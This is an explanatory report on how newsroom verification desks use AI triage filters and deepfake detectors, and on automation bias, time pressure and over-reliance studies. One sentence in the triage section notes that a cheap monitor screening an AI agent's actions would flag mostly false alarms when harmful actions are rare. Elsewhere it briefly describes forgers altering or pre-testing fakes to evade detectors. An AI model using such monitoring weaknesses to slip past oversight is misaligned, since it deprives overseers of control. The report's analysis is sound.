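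The 23 fact-checkers interviewed for *Misinformation as a harm* (2023) already weigh harm, but nobody can count harm the way they count views. Fact-checkers have tried the model in several regions since 2024, but Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently. He also wants independent researchers to compare its predictions with what happened. Until they do, a desk that ranks by predicted harm relies on a reasonable theory whose accuracy is unknown.

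### A worked example

Suppose that 5,000 items reach a desk every hour and 50 of them matter. A filter catches 90% of those 50, which is 45 items, and wrongly flags 5% of the other 4,950, which is about 248. It therefore flags about 293 items, and the share of them that matter is

45 ÷ (45 + 247.5) ≈ 15%.

The filter classifies 95% of items correctly, but most of its flags are false alarms because the items that don't matter outnumber the ones that do by 99 to 1.

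Ten people who each spend ten minutes on an item can check 60 items an hour. If they take the flagged items in random order, they reach about 9 of the 50 that matter. The filter flagged another 36 of them, but these are still waiting in a queue that grows by about 233 items an hour. The filter still helps a great deal, because 60 random checks of the whole stream would find less than one item that matters.

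The table shows what happens when the desk changes one thing at a time. The error rates for the stricter filters are invented, but they follow the usual pattern in which a filter that raises fewer false alarms also misses more.

| Set-up | Flags per hour | Share of flags that matter | Checks per hour | Important items reached, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original filter, random order | 293 | 15% | 60 | 9 |
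| Original filter, five-minute checks | 293 | 15% | 120 | 18 |
| Stricter: catches 70%, wrongly flags 1% | 85 | 41% | 60 | 25 |
| Stricter still: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.6% | 60 | 50% | 60 | 30 |
| Original filter, perfect ranking | 293 | 15% | 60 | 45 |

With the threshold that catches 70% of important items, the filter misses 15 of them instead of 5. The desk still checks far more important items because its staff waste less time on false alarms. A threshold can also be too strict. If the filter flags fewer than 60 items, some staff have nothing to check.

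A perfect ranking would put all 45 important items at the top of the list. No real system can do that, but even a moderately good ranking beats random order. Working down a ranked list until time runs out has the same effect as setting the threshold to pass exactly 60 items. The ranked list is more practical because the cut-off adjusts automatically when a colleague goes home or the number of incoming items doubles.

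Halving the time per item doubles the number of important items checkers reach, but the gain disappears if they then fail to recognise half of them. To clear all 293 flags, the ten checkers would have to spend only about two minutes on each. A desk could also save time by accepting the software's verdict when its confidence is high.

Benchmark scores can make a filter look much better than it would be on this desk, because test sets contain a much larger share of relevant items. In the English part of CheckThat! 2024, 88 of the 341 test sentences (26%) were worth checking. A system that found 80% of those, with 80% of its flags correct, would have wrongly flagged about 7% of the other sentences. With the same error rates on the desk's stream, where only 1% of items matter, about 10% of its flags would be correct. A monitor that uses little compute to screen an AI agent's actions would have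 the same problem if harmful actions are rare.

### Finding what the filter missed

If a filter discards a genuine video, nobody on the desk sees it, whereas a checker who wrongly rejects one usually leaves some record, and a colleague who reads it may notice the mistake. Even a journalist who searches for a particular item can misread the result. The Verification Assistant that Milner and colleagues describe shows matches from its database of known fakes only if they score over 40, so an empty result could mean either that nobody has debunked the claim or that the right match scored too low to appear.

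These misses can also distort the next version of the software. Nakov and colleagues warn that fact-checkers' past choices do not reliably show which claims deserved checking, because fact-checkers lack the time to check many worthwhile claims. A model that treats every unchecked claim as unimportant could learn to hide the same kinds of claim again.

Comparing the filter's output with an outside list can show which stories it missed. Liu and colleagues took 2,536 headlines that Reuters, the Associated Press and CNN had published in one week of 2016 and found that Tracer had detected about 70% of the stories. They report that coverage would rise to 95% if Tracer received 10% of Twitter's traffic instead of 2%. Most of the missing stories were therefore probably in tweets that Tracer never received, and the noise filter's error rate of under 1% does not count those misses. An outside list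 is also incomplete, since it contains only stories that other journalists found.

A desk can check a random sample of the items its filter discarded, as carefully as it checks flagged items, to find ones that everyone overlooked. In the worked example, the original filter discards about 4,700 items an hour and 5 of them matter, or roughly one in 940. If the desk spent 6 of its 60 hourly checks on discarded items, it would examine 48 in an eight-hour day and find one that matters about once every 20 days. If it checked flagged items in random order, it would also miss about one important flagged item an hour that it would otherwise have reached.

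A small sample with no misses is weak evidence that the filter works. If a desk checks *n* random items and finds no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 such checks, that limit is 1%, which would mean 47 missed items an hour, almost as many as the stream contains. About 3,000 checks with no misses would lower the limit to 5 an hour.

The desk can find more misses with the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. If it checks one in 10 items near the threshold and one in 1,000 of the others, it then has to count each miss near the threshold as 10 and each other miss as 1,000. It still has to sample the lowest scores, because a new kind of fake or an item in an unfamiliar language may score very low. The sampled items should look the same to checkers as any others in the queue,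 since people who know that the software has already rejected an item may give it less attention.

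## What do deadlines do to people who work with AI advice?

An item that passes triage often reaches a journalist with a score or label, and the journalist has minutes to decide how much weight to give that advice. Psychologists studied a similar problem in simulated cockpits long before newsrooms had detectors. They found that people follow automated advice even when better information is on the screen, and newer experiments have added a deadline.

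### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who did research together for NASA, were among the first to study automation bias. In one experiment, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, 80 students used a simplified flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on the map, and watched gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

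Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to flag six of them, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Missing something because the automation didn't flag it is called an omission error. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that contradicted the instruments. Students committed an average of 3.92 commission errors by following these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Excessive trust in the aid doesn't explain these errors, because the students thought its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

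The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about 6 fewer right on the 12 where it failed. At those rates, the benefit would disappear if the aid failed on about a fifth of events, assuming people did not become more careful as it got worse. This count also treats every event as equally important, which a newsroom can't do.

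A verification desk makes a commission error when it drops a genuine clip because of the AI's score, and an omission error when it passes a fake the AI didn't flag. The two errors may need different remedies. In a study of two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews were also as likely as people working alone to make either error. A second person probably helps more by rebuilding the evidence, as Full Fact's reviewers do, than by watching the same screen.

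Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and linked complacency to multitasking, when manual work competes with the automated task for attention. The students were steering while they monitored the gauges. Similarly, a journalist on a live story may be geolocating one clip while alerts arrive about others.

### Why haste should make people rely on advice more

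Anchoring is people's tendency to keep their judgements close to the first piece of information they receive, the anchor, even if it is irrelevant. The usual explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, which takes effort. Someone in a hurry stops adjusting sooner, so their answer stays closer to the anchor. If a detector gives a clip a 90% chance of being fake, a journalist with twenty minutes might find enough evidence to lower their own estimate to 30%, while one with two minutes might stop at 70%.

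Researchers often measure the pull of advice with a ratio:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. If a journalist first puts the chance that a clip is fake at 20%, sees a detector score of 80% and settles on 50%, the weight is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. Moving towards advice is not a mistake in itself. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although moving about 50% would generally be rational if the advice is well meant and independent of their own estimate.

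A time limit does not always create time pressure. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discuss models that compare the time available with the time a task requires. A 60-second limit should have little effect on a task that takes 40 seconds.

The anchoring account also implies that order matters. If people see the AI's answer first, haste should keep them close to it. If they commit to their own answer first, that answer may become the anchor, and haste could make them stick to it.

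### Prescribing medicine to aliens

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tests these ideas most directly, in two experiments. Online participants played doctors and prescribed one medicine to each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For example, one rule allowed tranquillisers for an alien with a migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, but participants had to work out from another rule whether it had low blood pressure. The best medicine scored 1, a medicine that worked but covered fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

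The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so its average score was

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.70.

Some participants saw the recommendation, with a short explanation, before they answered. Others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mix of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice. A fourth group worked without AI.

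Participants under time pressure saw one timer showing the time left in the session and another counting down from 60 seconds on each puzzle. The second timer turned orange, then red, then went negative, but nothing else happened to people who overran. Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of cases in which a participant gave the same answer as the AI when that answer was wrong or second-best.

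The first experiment had 159 participants, who each worked four five-minute shifts with the timers alternately on and off. The second had 316, who worked for 20 minutes with timers either on throughout or off throughout. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without timers first and the result with timers second.

| Experiment | Format | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Over-reliance |
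|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | – |
| 1 | Advice first | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 0.51 → 0.56 |
| 1 | Advice after | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 0.37 → 0.42 |
| 1 | Mixture | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 0.59 → 0.65 |
| 2 | No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| 2 | Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| 2 | Advice after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| 2 | Mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

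In the first experiment, timers did not significantly increase over-reliance on advice shown first (p = 0.13). One reason is that people who had worked a timed shift kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the "untimed" figures include people who had already learned to hurry. Those figures also show that people with advice first took only 48 seconds per puzzle without timers, so the average participant did not have to speed up to meet a 60-second limit.

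The second experiment avoided this problem because nobody switched between conditions. Without timers, people who saw advice first took 76 seconds, so the 60-second limit required faster work. Over-reliance in this format rose from 0.41 without timers to 0.59 with them (p = 0.008). All three AI formats took about the same time without timers, but with timers, advice first was significantly faster than the other two. Average scores did not differ significantly between the AI formats, with or without timers.

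Over-reliance rose by 0.18 while the score fell by only 0.03. The AI was wrong or second-best on about 40% of puzzles, so the increase affected only about 7% of all answers, and some of those still earned half a point. The scores of people without AI fell much more under time pressure, from 0.66 to 0.51. The advice seems to have prevented most of the damage that haste would otherwise have done, though the group without AI was small.

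The measure of over-reliance includes some agreement that is coincidental. Half of the AI's imperfect recommendations were second-best medicines, which participants could easily confirm as workable and might have chosen by themselves. The comparison between formats also relies on separate tests with and without timers, which are weaker evidence than a direct test of whether time pressure affected one format more than another.

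### The value of saved time

Following advice can be a sensible way to use scarce time if the AI is usually right. Response times from the second experiment allow a rough comparison over 20 minutes under time pressure. Someone who sees advice first takes 41 seconds per puzzle, completes about 29 puzzles and earns about 22 points. Someone who answers before seeing advice takes 55 seconds per puzzle, completes about 22 and earns about 17 points. The person who sees advice first earns more points, even though over-reliance is higher in that condition.

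The faster worker also loses more points, about 7.6 compared with 5.2. Giving advice first is therefore better only if a lost point counts less than about twice as much as an earned one. This assumes that more puzzles are always waiting and that there is no penalty for leaving one unfinished.

On a verification desk, the better format would depend on the decision. When a journalist is choosing which of forty clips to examine next, a mistake does little harm and speed matters. Broadcasting fabricated footage of an air strike probably does far more than twice as much harm as one correct decision does good, so the slower format would be better there, even though it is only slightly more accurate.

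The person's contribution also needs weighing against the time it takes. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.70 in almost no time, while people under time pressure who saw the advice first scored 0.74 on average and spent 41 seconds on each puzzle. Individuals differed widely, however. When Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by over-reliance, only the less over-reliant half achieved complementarity, which means beating both the AI alone and people without AI.

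This result follows partly from how people were split, because those who copy more wrong answers will score lower. Swaroop and colleagues therefore also sorted people by their over-reliance in the first ten minutes and measured their accuracy in the second ten. The pattern mostly held. Over-reliance in the first half strongly predicted over-reliance in the second, with or without timers (p < 0.0001). It therefore seems fairly stable within a person, at least over 20 minutes, but these data don't show whether it lasts from one day to the next.

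Personality questionnaires predicted over-reliance only weakly, if at all. Swaroop and colleagues also report that over-reliant people worked faster, but they give a correlation of −0.04 for the timed group, which is much too small to produce their p-value of 0.0008 in a sample of 138. One of the two figures must be wrong or mislabelled.

If over-reliance is stable, a system could adapt the timing of its advice to each person. In an exploratory analysis of the timed participants who got a mix of formats, over-reliant people scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they saw advice first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first, so delaying advice for everyone would slow down people who don't need the delay.

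Without timers, people who saw the mixture, and so got advice shown first on only some puzzles, over-relied on it more than people who got it on every puzzle (p = 0.001). This "scarcity effect" did not appear under time pressure, perhaps because the pressure had already increased over-reliance.

### Do experts resist the pressure?

Swaroop and colleagues' participants were lay people solving unfamiliar logic puzzles, with everything they needed on one screen and an explanation that was easy to check. A journalist has relevant experience but must look elsewhere for evidence, often without knowing whether it exists. These differences could make journalists rely on AI more or less than the participants did.

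Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The specialists did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the specialists had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

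Time pressure increased reliance here too. The average weight of advice, on a version of the measure that always falls between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). As in the alien experiment, hurrying increased error less with the AI than without it. The countdown raised the specialists' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI. More experienced specialists relied on the AI less.

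Rosbach and colleagues also examined judgements about whether tumour cells made up at least 25% of the sample, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. Wrong AI advice led specialists to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), and the countdown did not change this rate. The AI corrected an initially wrong judgement in only 29 cases, so it did slightly more harm than good at the threshold, even though it improved the average estimate.

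When specialists abandoned a correct judgement, their new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. But there were only 19 such cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so chance could easily explain the difference. The measure of reliance is also imperfect, because specialists made their two estimates a fortnight apart. Anyone who ignored the AI but gave a slightly different number the second time would still appear to have been influenced by it.

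*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same rise in reliance, from 0.49 to 0.55. It appears to draw on the same experiment, so it is not an independent replication.

### Answering before the advice arrives

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a common remedy for over-reliance, but its effect under time pressure depends on which part of the work is rushed. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the two faces showed the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

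People changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after the 2-second displays and 14.8% after the 10-second ones. Their first answers were less accurate after the shorter displays, so they disagreed with the system more often and had more reason to switch. Overall, the system's help raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but people would have done far better by accepting every verdict. They rejected many correct verdicts and missed most of the system's errors.

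Pressure did not significantly increase the number of system errors that people accepted, but the test was weak because the system made only two errors at each display time. On those trials, accuracy fell more under pressure, by 44% of its initial level with 2-second displays compared with 31% with 10-second ones. In an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces, Hua and colleagues found effects in the same direction, but they were not statistically significant.

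Rushing the final decision can have the opposite effect. Swaroop and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to reconsider usually reduced their reliance on the AI. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support in emergency medicine, describes the same pattern, in which people with more time to decide were more likely to abandon their first answer and accept the AI's.

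These results fit together if people in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer is easiest to keep. That is the AI's answer when the advice comes first, and their own when it comes after they have made a judgement, unless they had so little time to look that they have no confidence in it. In Hua and colleagues' experiment, people who had guessed switched to the system's answer on about a third of trials, while those who had been "definitely" sure switched on 6.7%. The rates were almost the same whether the system was right or wrong. Participants could not look at the faces again, whereas a journalist can replay a clip, but only if the deadline leaves time.

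Making people answer before they see the detector's verdict can stop them copying a wrong one, but a rushed journalist may also stick with a wrong first impression when the detector is right. Swaroop and colleagues' main measure does not capture this kind of under-reliance.

### Language models and longer tasks

Besides using a detector that gives a score, a journalist may ask a chatbot to summarise documents or compare accounts. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) studied this kind of help with 393 online participants. Each person read seven documents about a fictional town's contaminated water, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and wrote an essay on whether to accept the polluter's settlement offer. They had 10 or 30 minutes. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o was available for the first third of the time,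 the last third, throughout or not at all.

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Essays earned a point for each valid argument, cited document or judgement of a source's reliability, and average scores were 3.80 with early access, 3.49 with continuous access and 2.75 with no access. With 30 minutes, however, people who began by working alone tended to do better. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so people may not notice what they lose by using the chatbot.

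These findings suggest that AI help at the start may suit a desk's live decision, while a fact-checker with two days might do better to read the evidence first. But the experiment did not test whether people resist bad advice. Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own testing in which the chatbot misrepresented a document. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a stronger one might help people more even when they have plenty of time.

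Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, looked at work that takes hours. They gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. Software recorded their screens and keystrokes, and a language model estimated the steps that an average developer would have needed without AI. The score is

offloading = (steps without AI − steps with AI) ÷ steps without AI.

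If a job would take ten steps without AI and takes six with it, the score is 0.4. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451, and those with four averaged 0.308 (p = 0.018). The one-hour group also reused the AI's output more directly and went back and forth with it less. Simpler measures, such as the share of AI-written code in the final program, did not differ significantly between the groups.

This is weaker evidence about deadlines than it appears, because Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, and used the difference between the groups to show that their score works. The same result can't fully establish both that the score works and that time pressure increases reliance. The score also doesn't measure whether the reliance was a mistake. In general, developers who offloaded more to the AI understood their own programs less, but a few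 scored high on both offloading and understanding because they used the AI to learn about unfamiliar code.

Neither experiment measured how often people under a deadline accept a language model's false answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians, despite their training, showed automation bias in their diagnoses when the language model they used was wrong. That finding doesn't show how a deadline affects the bias.

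### Timers without penalties

Participants in the alien experiment faced no penalty for ignoring the 60-second timer, although the best performer in each group won a $3 bonus. A newsroom that misses a deadline can lose the story. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the pathology experiment also differs from real clinics, where the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown on each one.

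In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but also tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, though this last difference was a trend rather than a firm result. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used time limits and financial incentives in a task of spotting spam reviews, and found that pressure could improve or worsen people's use of advice, depending on how the AI's advice was explained.

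Time pressure can also change which mistakes people make. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high pressure. The share of targets missed rose by 9.4 percentage points, while the false alarm rate rose by only 4.0. An automated aid didn't help, as accuracy was 86.3% with it and 88.3% without it. If journalists searching a video for signs of manipulation behave the same way, a tighter deadline would mainly make them miss real signs.

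## Do journalists and investigators trust their tools too much?

Fact-checkers are mostly sceptical of AI detectors, but some journalists still give a detector's result too much weight, especially when it matches what they already suspected. This is confirmation bias. It can look like automation bias, but here the journalist forms a view first and then treats the result as conclusive.

### Journalists in a role-playing game

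The most direct evidence comes from *Dungeons & Deepfakes* (Sohrawardi, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 24 journalists in the United States. It borrowed its format from the game Dungeons & Dragons. A researcher described a breaking story, the journalist chose what to do next, and each choice had consequences. The journalists could also use DeFake, a deepfake detector the researchers had built for newsrooms.

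Scott Morgan, a radio reporter, tried an early version and described it in South Carolina Public Radio's *Deepfakes*. Morgan played an editor at a large news agency. A colleague pointed out a tweet from Elon Musk's verified account, with a video attached, announcing that Musk was stepping down as head of Tesla. Morgan phoned Tesla but couldn't reach the right person, and a contact inside the company knew nothing. The supposed successor's Twitter account contained a single tweet.

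Meanwhile, the screen still showed three buttons: publish the story as fake, publish it as real, or publish nothing. The tweet had 3,000 views within 15 minutes, so waiting had a downside too. Morgan held the story and only told followers that the news was unverified. A notice then appeared on Musk's account that someone had hacked it, and Tesla's shares fell 5% in the game.

Morgan used DeFake in two later scenarios with videos of Anthony Fauci and a former Biden campaign manager. DeFake rated both videos as probably fake, but Morgan already found the circumstances suspicious. Cases like these make it hard to tell how much a detector mattered, because a journalist who ignored it would have made the same decision as one who trusted it. Measuring over-reliance requires cases in which the detector is wrong.

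In the main study, journalists began with traditional checks, such as contacting established sources, and could turn to the detector when they got stuck or ran short of time, according to the University of Mississippi's *Researchers Study How Deepfake Detection Tools Influence Journalists*. They checked videos more thoroughly when the story had a high social or political impact. Other people may also respond to the stakes. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* describes a 2025 online experiment on deepfake detection in which 400 participants adjusted their dependence on AI according to the risk they perceived.

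A few of the journalists relied on the detector too much, especially when it agreed with their first impression. CJR's *What Journalists Should Know About Deepfake Detection in 2025* (2025), which quotes the study, adds that this also happened when other checks were inconclusive. When the detector contradicted the other evidence, journalists often became less certain. Some doubted steps they had already taken or became suspicious of other characters in the scenario.

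When a detector confirms a journalist's hunch, the journalist may stop checking. Their agreement also adds little if both are responding to the same thing, such as unnaturally smooth skin. When other checks have failed, the decision depends almost entirely on the detector, which may handle the clip badly. Poor lighting and heavy compression, which Sohrawardi lists among the things that make detectors less accurate, also make it harder for a person to recognise a street.

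The study shows that some professionals over-rely on a detector, but it is too small to show how many. If "a few" meant three of the 24, the true share among similar journalists could be from about 3% to 32%. The game may also have made players unusually wary. Morgan found it easier to be suspicious when expecting tricks, and thought afterward that Sohrawardi might change how he presented the scenarios so that later players would be slower to see red flags.

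The researchers later ran the game in Bangladesh. Across the two countries, time pressure, the story's impact and explicit suspicion about a video affected how journalists used the detector, and the journalists showed both automation bias and confirmation bias. Most deepfake detectors work poorly in Bangla, according to Prothom Alo's *Digital manipulation*. A Bangladeshi journalist who trusts a detector as much as an American colleague does will therefore probably make more mistakes.

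### How often the tools are right

Whether someone trusts a tool too much depends on how accurate the tool is. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026), two investigators with law-enforcement experience tested six free tools.

Three of these are forensic tools, which display possible traces of editing and leave the user to judge whether the image is fake. One common method, error level analysis, highlights areas of a picture that compress differently from the rest. The other three are AI classifiers, which label an image real or fake and give a confidence score. The investigators ran the forensic tools on 100 images (63 fake) and the classifiers on a different set of 150 (90 fake).

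| Tool | Type | Images | Fakes caught | Genuine images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | Forensic | 100 | 83% | 70% |
| FotoForensics | Forensic | 100 | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify | Forensic | 100 | 87% | 38% |
| FaceOnLive | AI classifier | 150 | 70% | 92% |
| Bitmind | AI classifier | 150 | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | AI classifier | 150 | 48% | 93% |
| One investigator, by eye | None | 150 | 94% | 93% |

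The forensic tools caught most of the fakes but raised many false alarms. InVID & WeVerify, a browser plugin popular with journalists, led to false alarms on 23 of the 37 genuine images. The classifiers rarely flagged a genuine image, but even the best one missed 30% of the fakes.

If one in ten images reaching a desk were fake, InVID & WeVerify would flag about 9 fakes and 56 genuine pictures out of every 100 images, so only about one flag in seven would be right. Out of the same 100, FaceOnLive would flag about 7 fakes and 7 genuine pictures, and would miss 3 fakes. A desk that dropped everything InVID & WeVerify flagged would lose more than half of its genuine pictures. It could also help people deny real events. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes this problem as the "liar's dividend", in which authentic evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake as fakes become more common.

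The 94% accuracy comes from one investigator, who looked only at the classifiers' 150 images. This investigator beat the classifiers, but the test doesn't directly compare a person with the forensic tools, which were tested on different images and whose results already include an investigator's judgement.

The result may not last, either. The investigator looked for mismatched eyes, badly drawn teeth and weapons with missing parts. Some of the fakes came from older generators such as Midjourney v6 and StyleGAN3, and newer generators probably make fewer of these mistakes. Classifiers could also get worse as generators improve, unless developers keep retraining them.

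### Why agreement between detectors is weak evidence

Fact-checkers often deal with unreliable detectors by consulting more than one. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) draws on interviews with ten fact-checking professionals from five continents. Five of them described cross-checking verdicts, for example by running the same image or video through several tools.

How much this helps depends on whether the tools make different mistakes. Suppose a journalist thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or fake. A detector that misses 30% of fakes and passes 92% of genuine clips, which are FaceOnLive's rates on images, labels it real. The chance that the clip is fake falls to

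0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.92) ≈ 25%.

If another detector with the same error rates also passes the clip, and the two make mistakes independently, the chance falls to

0.30² ÷ (0.30² + 0.92²) ≈ 10%.

A third independent detector would reduce the chance to about 3%. But if all three always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 25%, and the journalist learns nothing from the extra two. Real detectors fall between these extremes.

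Rettinger and colleagues' results show that similar detectors can fail on the same images. All three classifiers missed every one of the ten images made with HeyGen, a commercial service that generates avatars. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have missed the same image about 7 times across all 90 fakes, fewer than the 10 from HeyGen alone. Agreement among the three classifiers that a HeyGen image is real is therefore no evidence that it is.

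Detectors share blind spots partly because they learn from examples. Reuters Institute's *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections* explains that a detector's accuracy depends on its training data, and that most developers of online tools disclose too little about how they built them. Journalists therefore usually can't tell whether two detectors learned from similar fakes. CJR's guide adds that forgers can alter an image to evade detection, for instance by smoothing its textures or changing the lighting. A forger could also test a clip on the popular free detectors and post it only once it passes all of them.

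Methods within one tool can share a weakness too. InVID & WeVerify's documentation says that any single method may flag an authentic image, and advises users to look for agreement among several. But for one genuine photograph, error level analysis and several compression tests all highlighted overlapping areas because of a brightly coloured object against a contrasting background.

Agreement is more convincing when the evidence comes from different sources, such as a detector's score, the location of a street and a phone call to the uploader, because these are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Even a person and a classifier looking at the same picture can complement each other. FaceOnLive disagreed with the investigator on about 35 of the 150 images and was right on about 6 of those, catching roughly two-thirds of the investigator's 9 or so mistakes.

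An investigator could therefore gain a lot by looking again at the 35 images where the two disagreed. But switching to FaceOnLive's answer on all of them would have cut the investigator's accuracy from 94% to 79%.

### Distrust and unused tools

Like the fact-checkers in earlier interviews, those who spoke to Warren and colleagues in mid-2024 doubted that software could reach verdicts on claims. They worried about bias, invented facts and claims that are neither wholly true nor wholly false. They were more willing to use detectors for images and video, though several found the results hard to interpret. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical. He would want to know the reason for the remaining doubt, such as a source whose author often had papers retracted.

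In the same interviews, an Indian fact-checker described being about 50% sure that an item was AI-generated and feeling more confident after a detector flagged it. Some added confidence is reasonable if the detector is fairly accurate, but it would be a mistake to treat the percentage on the screen as the probability that the item is fake. Rettinger and colleagues found that confidence scores could stay high even when a classifier had missed a fake.

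*From Trust to Truth* (Solopova, 2025) found similar doubts in Germany and Ukraine. Fact-checkers in both countries said that people currently identify deepfakes better and faster than software does. Staff at VoxUkraine, a Ukrainian organisation, found that detectors were usually right about what they flagged but often missed fakes that a person would easily catch. The tools also did much worse with screenshots than with original images. In the fact-checkers' experience, software failed on the hard cases and handled only the easy ones, which took them little time anyway.

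Solopova also asked 13 fact-checkers, developers and officials how accurate a tool had to be before they would use it, offer it to a client or adopt it in government. The answers averaged about 93% among German fact-checkers and 70% among Ukrainian ones. None of the six tools that Rettinger and colleagues tested would meet the German average, since the best classified 79% of images correctly. However, the groups in the survey were tiny, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The broadcaster DW therefore looks for tools that perform consistently on real and fake material.

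Some tools never become part of the daily routine. DW had worked on a deepfake detector called Digger for three or four years and still wasn't satisfied enough to adopt it fully. Of the older tools newsrooms had developed with research partners, only InVID came up in Solopova's interviews as part of a team's toolkit. VoxUkraine tried to define a task for AI using its propaganda database but couldn't find one it was ready to hand over. In Norway, Samuelsen, Kalsnes and Steensen (2025), in *The Relevance of Technology to Information Verification*, cite earlier research in which journalists used and valued new verification tools less than the industry's accounts suggest.

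Cost also affects these choices. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees could not afford paid tools, and others preferred free ones so that readers could repeat their checks. Free detectors can leave a question unresolved. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* describes a viral picture that supposedly showed Mexico's President López Obrador with the drug lord El Chapo. Public detectors gave conflicting results on two versions of the picture, which added to the confusion. More advanced tools settled the matter with high confidence, but journalists and civil society groups rarely have access to them.

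Even the police may need outside help to tell whether a recording is fake. In January 2024, a recording that seemed to capture a Baltimore-area school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks went viral. Several local outlets reported that it was unverified, but many also interviewed parents and others in the community, which spread the allegation further. The principal received death threats. CJR's guide recounts that investigators eventually established that an employee had made the recording with AI voice cloning, and that CNN reported the police had consulted two forensic experts and the FBI. A local newsroom with a free audio detector would have had little chance of determining whether the recording was real on the day it went viral.

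Much of this distrust looks justified, given how often detectors fail. It turns into under-reliance when staff ignore a tool that could catch their own mistakes. The Berlin broadcaster RBB sees AI as an extra check that could catch errors people make when tired. The German newsroom CORRECTIV traditionally has three people review each piece independently, which it calls the six-eye principle. Solopova asks whether AI could count as the third reviewer or only as a fourth. Adding AI as a fourth might improve accuracy but wouldn't save the reviewers any time, while using it as the third would replace a person who probably makes different mistakes from the software.

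DW wants its journalists to be able to check material themselves before they consult AI, but writing down an answer first doesn't prevent the confirmation bias that appeared in the role-playing game. Journalists who have done so may need a reason to keep looking after the software confirms their answer.

### Does editorial authority drift to the software?

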